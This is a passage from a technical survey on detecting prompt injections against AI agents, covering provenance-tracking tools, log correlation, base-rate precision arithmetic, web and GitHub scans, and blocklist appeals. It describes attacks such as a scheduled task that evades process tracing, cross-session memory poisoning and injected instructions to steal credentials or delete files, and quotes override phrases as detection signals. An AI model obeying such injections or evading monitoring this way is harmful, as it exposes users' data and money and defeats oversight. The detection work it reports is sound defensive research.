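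Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, point out that an attacker can avoid both the time window and the process family tree by waiting. In their example, an agent adds a task to the computer's hourly schedule and exits. An hour later, the scheduler runs the task, which gives the attacker control of a command line. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and the hour's delay is far longer than the half-second window.

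AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt a number and attaches it to everything that follows. A process passes the number to the programs it starts and the files it writes, and any program that later opens one of those files also receives it. In the scheduler test, the number connected the attack to the original request. In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction to a file and a later session followed it, and AgentLoupe connected the two.

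Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they don't report running it on them. They also acknowledge they haven't measured how often their labels spread too far or fail to spread. Labels that spread too far could be a serious problem, because a file that many programs read could connect one prompt to much of the computer's activity.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows agents' influence through files, but it doesn't read prompts. Its log can show that a program used a file the agent wrote, but not why the agent wrote it. The log could supply the missing links in session 41 only if another log had recorded the user's request.

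All three systems slow the computer only a little:

| System | Measured by | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% |

The tests used different computers and tasks, and Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times, so small differences mean little. The figures also exclude the overhead of having a second LLM read the records.

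### Results from a large company

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on detection because they tested their system, ADR, on labelled tasks and also ran it at Uber for more than ten months. ADR collects prompts, the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results from the files that coding assistants keep on employees' computers. One LLM screens every session, and another investigates the suspicious ones and can consult the tools' source code, a list of known attacks and company policy.

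| Test | Attacks found | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, Li and colleagues' own benchmark | 28 of 42 | 0 of 260 |
| AgentDojo | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 |

Three rival detectors flagged between 30 and 40 of the harmless tasks in ADR-Bench and found at most 17 attacks. Without its first screening, ADR found about 80 per cent of the attacks instead of 67 per cent, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29 per cent more per task.

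At Uber, 34 per cent of the alerts that reached human reviewers were real problems, 17 per cent were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers, and 49 per cent were false. Li and colleagues attribute many of the false alerts to complicated but innocent sessions, such as those analysing large amounts of code. The most frequent real problem was an exposed password or key, so we can learn little from these figures about injections on web pages. In a staged attack, however, ADR traced an injection from an email, through a work ticket, to an agent that read credentials and sent them out.

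### Missing keys and chance sequences

The simplest reason a join fails is that the two logs have no key in common. If an assistant fetches pages on its vendor's servers, the vendor may have the only record of the page and the user's company the only record of the payment.

Logs can also omit the field needed to distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an agent with a program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. They differ only in the remote service they connect to, which for the agent is an LLM. A detector that doesn't record the service's identity must either flag both or miss the agent.

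The session number stops being useful when an attack spans several sessions. For example, an agent might save a page's instruction to its memory on Monday and follow it on Thursday. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that giving an LLM every prompt from every session in order does not solve this problem. It recommends keeping a small, ranked selection of the most suspicious fragments from all sessions.

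Time is the easiest key to find for linking records, but it is also the easiest to misuse. If an agent's programs produce 20 events a second, a half-second window contains about 10, and most may have nothing to do with the LLM's last response. The problem is worse when an agent works on several tasks at once.

Even a meaningful sequence of actions may be normal. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested detectors on attacks that change an agent's own stored files. The agent read one file and then wrote another at nearly the same rate in attacks and in clean runs. One detector that looks for unusual sequences of system calls flagged 26 of 28 clean cases. A shopping agent also routinely reads a page and then pays, so the rule for session 41 compares the payment with the request and the page's text instead of relying on the order of events.

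### Alarms that come too late

Records can arrive late or in the wrong order. If the payment record reaches the detector before the user's request to buy something, a legitimate purchase looks unauthorised. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore recommends storing the time of each event separately from the time the detector processed it, and allowing late records to change a finding.

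Waiting for late records reduces mistakes but gives the attacker more time. ADR collects its logs once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that employees' credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. They added a simple check for passwords and keys that runs before a prompt leaves the computer. It correctly blocked 206 credentials and wrongly blocked 6. This worked because keys have a recognisable form, but a check for injected payments at that point would need the session's history because they have no such form.

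A security team that discovers an injection late can still look for earlier victims by searching old logs for every agent that read the page and checking what each one did next. Since about two-thirds of the archived pages already had an injection a year earlier, the search may need to go back a long way.

### What the logs reveal about users

Keeping a year of logs puts users' privacy at risk, because the records that make correlation possible are also very private. A user may ask an agent about an illness or have it open a bank statement, and a full log would contain both the question and the page. AgentSight and AgentLoupe record the contents of messages that the user's software had encrypted. A thief who obtained such a log could learn more from it than from many injections.

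Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months. Its software removes passwords and keys where it can, only security staff have access, and legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before its launch. These precautions are sensible, but the records can still contain other private information, such as a medical question.

A company could store much less and still apply the rule for session 41. The browser could decide on the user's computer whether the request covers a payment and whether the target appears in the page. It would send the company only the session number, the kind of action, the two answers and the page's address. The browser could keep the full text for a few days, and longer only after an alarm. But investigators would have less to search when they learn of a new attack, and they couldn't check whether the browser's answers were right.

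Fingerprints are a possible compromise. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* suggests content commitments, which let a company prove later what a text contained without keeping the text in the log. An investigator with a copy of the malicious page could compute its fingerprint and find the agents that read exactly that version. But changing a single letter changes an ordinary fingerprint, so the search would miss versions of the page with a different date or visitor's name. Fingerprints also give little protection to short or predictable texts, because someone with the log can guess a text and check whether its fingerprint matches one in the log.

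## False alarms when billions of pages are scanned

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when nearly every page it scans is harmless, as on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in their Common Crawl data. That is a base rate of about 8 per million, a lower bound because their phrase list can't have caught every injection.

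Suppose a crawler scans the same pages with a detector that has 90 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, which is far lower than any detector achieved in the BrowseSafe++ tests.

1. It flags 90 per cent of the 9,676 pages with injections, or about 8,700.
2. It wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 1.2 billion pages, or about 1.2 million.
3. Its precision is 8,700 / (8,700 + 1,200,000), or 0.7 per cent.

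There are about 138 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

For a recall r, a false positive rate f and a base rate b, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). Half the alarms are real when rb = f(1 − b), which here requires a false positive rate of about 7 per million. Better recall hardly helps, since even a detector that found every injection would have a precision of only 0.8 per cent with the same false positive rate. *PromptShield* (2025) therefore argues that developers should concentrate on keeping the false positive rate low rather than treat false alarms and missed attacks as equally important.

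The result depends on how many real injections there are and which ones are counted. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Pages that count as real | Number in 1.2 billion | Precision | False positive rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those confirmed | 9,676 | 0.7% | 7 per million |
| Ten times as many | 96,760 | 6.8% | 73 per million |
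| Only those with dangerous commands or attempts to steal data | 151 | 0.01% | 0.1 per million |

Even if the phrase list missed nine out of ten injections, precision would still be below 7 per cent. The last row uses the 157 injections with damaging commands and the 13 meant to extract data. These injections were on at most 151 pages, some of which may have come from Censys or Shodan instead of Common Crawl. The study has no category for unauthorised payments, so the true number of dangerous pages could be higher.

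The last row also overstates the detector's performance, because it leaves out alarms about injections that are real but not dangerous. If the detector never flagged an ordinary page but could not tell a harmless injection, such as a joke about cabbages, from a dangerous one, such as an order to delete files, only about one in 64 of its alarms would concern a dangerous instruction.

No published test of whole pages is large enough to show that a detector meets these requirements. If a detector flags none of n harmless pages, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 7 per million would take about 430,000 harmless pages with no false alarms, and BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 harmless pages.

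Precision also depends on which harmless items the detector scans. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that examine records of an agent's behaviour. One detector, LR-C, scored a random attack higher than a random harmless run about 88 per cent of the time, but when attacks made up 2 per cent of the runs, it raised 12 false alerts for each true one. Its precision was 11.7 per cent if the harmless runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9 per cent if they were all easy to mistake for attacks.

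### Google's three stages

The usual remedy is to filter in stages, so that the slower and more careful checks have fewer harmless pages to deal with. Google scanned Common Crawl in this way for its report of April 2026:

1. A search for popular phrases, such as "if you are an AI", selected the candidate pages.
2. Gemini judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged to the rest of the page or seemed out of place.
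3. People reviewed the classified results.

A phrase search makes a good first stage because it flags so few ordinary pages. Google gives no counts, but the list used by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 20,350 Common Crawl pages, of which 10,674 had no confirmed injection. The false positive rate was therefore only 9 per million, and 48 per cent of the flagged pages had a confirmed injection.

The next detector can then be much less accurate. If an LLM kept 95 per cent of the real pages and wrongly kept 10 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive 9,192 real pages and 1,067 harmless ones. The same 10 per cent error rate on the whole crawl would produce 120 million false alarms.

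The harmless pages left after a phrase search are the most easily confused with real attacks. Many of Google's false matches were in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. One example was a public GitHub collection of attack texts for researchers.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that scored 0.988 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, in a conventional test, but wrongly flagged 31 per cent of 872 harmless prompts about security from public collections. Retraining it with 419 more harmless examples cut its errors on similar, specially written prompts from 48 to 0.1 per cent, but left the rate on the public prompts at 31 per cent.

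These were short English prompts rather than web pages, and Gemini had the advantage of processing each passage in the context of its page. But if Google's second stage wrongly kept 31 per cent of the harmless pages in the example above, precision before human review would fall from 90 to 74 per cent.

### What Google found and could not measure

Most of the injections that Google found fell into six categories.

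| Category | What the text tries to do |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Change the assistant's tone, for example by making it tweet like a bird |
| Helpful guidance | Add relevant context to a summary |
| Search promotion | Make assistants favour one business over its rivals |
| Deterring AI agents | Keep agents away, or send them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Collect private data and send it to the author |
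| Destruction | Delete all the files on the user's machine |

According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of the theft attempts asked for IP addresses and credentials to be sent to an email address. Google found only a few such attempts and thought most people writing malicious text were experimenting or playing pranks. It didn't find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

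Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It interprets this as growing interest in such attacks, which is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence on its own. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32 per cent and could easily be chance. If the cases were independent, the November count would have to be about 90 or more to make chance unlikely, and higher still if some cases were copied from the same template. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size.

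The report gives no error rate for Gemini or the reviewers, and no estimate of how many injections the phrase search missed. The missing estimate matters most, because a page that contains none of the phrases never reaches Gemini. If the phrase search found 60 per cent of injections, Gemini kept 95 per cent of those and the reviewers kept 98 per cent of what Gemini passed on, overall recall would be 56 per cent. Even if Gemini and the reviewers missed nothing, recall would be only 60 per cent. Google acknowledges that its approach may miss uncommon signatures.

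Checking the unmatched pages by hand is impractical. If the phrase list of Khodayari and colleagues missed as many pages as it found, a person would have to read about 124,000 unmatched pages, on average, to find one injection. The missed pages could also distort the trend. If attackers stopped using the stock phrases, the scan would show fewer malicious cases even if attacks were increasing.

### Counts from a similar filter on GitHub

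*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives the counts that Google left out, although for GitHub instead of the web. It covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. A trial using 3,721 phrases left 123 candidates from one month after some automatic filtering, and 116 of them were false alarms, including reports and discussions that quoted attacks. Because of this result, Nakibly and Babo began their search with hidden text instead.

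The table shows how many items remained after each step and what share of them the researchers eventually confirmed. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Step | Items left | Hidden text meant for AI | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 142,716,078 | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 | 0.05% | 0.0009% |
| Flagged by a fast LLM | 34,448 | 6.6% | 0.1% |
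| Kept by a stronger LLM | 13,141 | 17% | 0.3% |
| Not copied from a project's template | 5,251 | 43% | 0.8% |
| Confirmed by people | 2,281 | 100% | 1.9% |

Each step considerably raised the share of real cases, but two LLMs in succession still left more than four false alarms for every real case. Even the confirmed texts were mostly harmless. Two-thirds were notes for coordinating a project's own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

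The stronger LLM was particularly poor at recognising attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but people confirmed only 32 of these. It put another 11 confirmed attacks in a milder category, for text that steers what an agent writes. An operator who reviewed only the items labelled as attacks would therefore have missed about a quarter of the confirmed attacks.

The researchers also excluded instructions in plain view at the start of filtering, so the census doesn't count attacks that GitHub users left visible. They didn't review the 4.9 million items with hidden text that the fast LLM rejected.

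For the web, the count of 8 pages per million is sounder than Nakibly and Babo's figure of about 13 injections per million pages, which was calculated by dividing injections from Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan by the number of Common Crawl pages alone. They say their figure is close to GitHub's 16 per million items.

### Multiplying the evidence

A staged filter discards a page as soon as one stage clears it. A detector can instead keep every signal and weigh them together with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20 per cent. The rule is:

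odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each signal

The base rate here gives prior odds of about 1 to 124,000. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of pages with injections that show the signal, divided by the share of harmless pages that show it. For the detector in the opening example, this is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Multiplying the prior odds by 900 gives odds of 1 to 138, which is the same 0.7 per cent as before.

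The figures in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Signal | Pages with an injection | Harmless pages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility: the page hides a full sentence | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Intent: an LLM judges that a text tries to direct an AI system | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Site history: the site had an injection last year | 50% | 1% | 50 |

If a page shows all three signals, the combined ratio is 4 × 900 × 50, or 180,000. The odds become 180,000 to 124,000, a probability of 59 per cent, which is only slightly better than even.

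A missing signal is also evidence. If the page has no hidden sentences, the ratio for visibility is 20 / 80, or 0.25, and the probability falls to 8 per cent.

Likelihood ratios have to be estimated from the kind of page that the detector will scan. On GitHub, only 3.4 per cent of items had hidden text after Nakibly and Babo filtered out common machine markers, so hidden text could have a likelihood ratio as high as 29. The ratio is much lower on the web, where most sites hide text for harmless reasons.

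### Signals that occur together

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among real injections and among harmless pages. Hidden text and override phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" probably aren't independent. Attackers hide these phrases because visitors would find them strange, but some harmless pages also combine the two. For example, a security course might hide a sample injection so that students can test an assistant on it.

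Suppose, again with invented figures, that among a million harmless pages, 200,000 hide a sentence, 100 contain an override phrase and 60 do both. If the two signals were independent, only 20 pages would have both. Among real injections, suppose that 80 per cent are hidden, 90 per cent use an override phrase and 75 per cent show both signals.

| | Likelihood ratio for both signals | Probability of an injection |
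|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the separate ratios | 4 × 9,000 = 36,000 | 22% |
| Counting pages with both signals | 0.75 / 0.00006 = 12,500 | 9% |

Multiplying the evidence from the two signals as if they were independent makes an injection seem more than twice as likely as it is. This happens because the signals overlap among harmless pages, which triples the number that show both, from 20 to 60. The overlap among real injections has a small opposite effect, raising the share that show both from 72 to 75 per cent.

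One remedy is to calculate the ratio for hidden text only among pages that already contain an override phrase. In this example, 83 per cent of those with injections contain a hidden sentence, compared with 60 per cent of the harmless ones, so the ratio is 1.4 instead of 4. Khodayari and colleagues could calculate the real ratio from the matches they rejected.

A detector can also count the same evidence twice without anyone noticing. If the developer tells an LLM judge that a passage is hidden, the judge's verdict on intent already reflects that fact, and multiplying the verdict by a separate ratio for visibility counts it again.

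A classifier's score must also be adjusted for how rare injections are. If half the training examples were attacks, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. With prior odds of 1 to 124,000, the probability of an injection is then less than 0.01 per cent, not 90 per cent.

Many scores are also poorly calibrated. Shire and Kim trained a classifier that gave scores of 0.9 or more to 32 per cent of their harmless test prompts that resembled injections. Even if every attack had scored that high, the likelihood ratio for such a score would be only about 3 on these prompts. Raising the threshold enough to remove these false alarms would also mean missing many attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers the opposite mistake, where a detector gives a real attack a very low score and the software treats this as strong evidence that the text is safe.

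### What a false alarm costs

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a detector's ability to rank texts by risk from its ability to decide which ones to block. A crawler mainly needs the ranking. No user is waiting, so it can queue suspicious pages for people to review, starting with the highest scores. If the reviewers have time for 10,000 pages, the threshold is the score of the 10,000th page. A false alarm wastes about a minute of a reviewer's time, unless the reviewer mistakenly confirms it.

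A browser tool has to decide immediately, and its false alarms interrupt the user. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a person who opens 100 pages a day gets about one false warning a day. If injections were as common in those pages as in Common Crawl, that person would open a page containing one about every three and a half years, after more than 1,200 false warnings, and most people would have stopped reading the warnings by then.

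The actual interval could be much longer or shorter, because people don't open random pages from an archive. But the example shows why a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a common limit in research papers, is too high for a tool that interrupts the user on every alarm. Limiting false warnings to one a month would require a rate of about 0.03 per cent, and limiting them to one a year would require 0.0027 per cent.

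Agents make the problem worse because they open more pages. If an agent reads 50 pages for one task and the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per page gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports both the share of tasks and the share of individual tool outputs with a false alarm.

On a company network where 1,000 employees each open 100 pages a day, the same 1 per cent rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Shire and Kim point out that if the filter blocks the text, the model never receives it. Rephrasing the request won't get the page past the filter, though it sometimes helps when an assistant refuses a harmless request.

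### Different thresholds for different responses

A milder response can justify a lower threshold. The rule for the browser classifiers is to respond when the odds of an injection are greater than F to M, where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed attack. The table assumes that a missed attack takes up 1,000 minutes of somebody's time and uses invented values for F. The last column shows the combined likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach if the odds start at 1 to 124,000.

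| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond above this probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler puts the page in a review queue | 1 minute | 0.1% | 124 |
| Browser asks the user before a payment | 5 minutes | 0.5% | 620 |
| Browser or network filter blocks the page | 50 minutes | 4.8% | 6,200 |
| Operator puts the whole site on a shared blocklist | 10,000 minutes | 91% | 1.24 million |

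An alarm from the detector in the opening example, with a ratio of 900, would justify reviewing the page or asking the user about it, but not blocking it. The three signals with a combined probability of 59 per cent would justify blocking the page, but a person should check the evidence before anyone adds the site to a shared list.

These thresholds also depend on the AI system. If an assistant can only write summaries and a missed attack wastes 20 minutes, blocking would be worthwhile only above 71 per cent.

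Asking the user only before a payment also lets the browser ignore most false alarms, because the agent can read other wrongly flagged pages without interrupting anyone. If an agent makes two payments a day and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the pages involved, the user gets one unnecessary question every 50 days. This approach suits attacks that could cost the user money, but it doesn't stop dishonest recommendations.

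*PromptShield* runs the detector on labelled texts and calculates recall and false alarms at many possible thresholds to find the one that gives a chosen false positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they are. In real use, the operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the pages it will be applied to.

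An operator who needs a very low false positive rate can also use unlabelled pages to set the detector's threshold. For example, the operator could score 10 million ordinary pages and choose a threshold that flags only 150 of them. Even if all 150 alarms were false, the false positive rate on those pages would be 15 per million. However, this method doesn't estimate recall, and a threshold that strict may miss most attacks.

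### Site owners listed by mistake

A shared blocklist can harm people who never used the detector. If AI assistants refuse to read a shop's website, the shop may lose customers without knowing why, since its pages still work in an ordinary browser.

Listing sites directly from a phrase search would cause this harm on a large scale. Khodayari and colleagues found phrase matches on 999 hosts in Common Crawl but confirmed injections on only 285, so 71 per cent of the sites on such a list would be there by mistake.

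Human review would remove most of those mistakes, but the operator might still blame the wrong person. In Common Crawl alone, site owners had introduced the injections on only 179 of the 285 hosts (63 per cent), compared with 92 per cent in the combined data. The injections came from users on 81 other hosts, for example in comments, and from third-party material such as job adverts on the remaining 25. Blocklisting whole sites would therefore punish 106 owners, or 37 per cent, for text that somebody else wrote.

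Nakibly and Babo had a similar problem identifying who wrote hidden instructions. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so any hidden instructions in the template seem to come from whoever posts the issue or request. Template text was the only hidden text in 60 per cent of the items that the stronger LLM kept, so blocking the accounts that posted them would have been unfair.

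A blocklist operator should therefore list a whole site only when its owner clearly wrote the injection. Each entry should also expire unless a new scan finds the injection, because many injections disappear within months.

Owners also need a way to appeal. The operator should tell them which passage caused the listing, when the crawler captured it and what kind of harm the passage might do. This reveals little to an attacker, who already knows the text. Publishing the detector's exact score, however, would help attackers test new wordings. A person who did not make the original decision should review the appeal, since an LLM that misjudged a security article once may well misjudge it again.

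Some owners who appeal will dispute the policy rather than the facts. For example, an owner may admit to writing a notice against AI training but argue that the request is reasonable. The reviewer then has to decide whether the text could harm a user.

Dishonest owners will use the appeal process too. A scammer can remove an injection, win the appeal and put the text back, or show the clean page only to the reviewer's crawler. The operator can restore the site promptly and then scan it again at unpredictable times with a crawler that imitates the AI systems being protected. A second confirmed injection could lead to a longer listing.

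Successful appeals can help improve the detector, because each one provides a harmless page that it got wrong. They undercount the mistakes, though, because many owners will never discover that an AI system is avoiding their site. To estimate the error rate, the operator should also have people recheck a random sample of the list.
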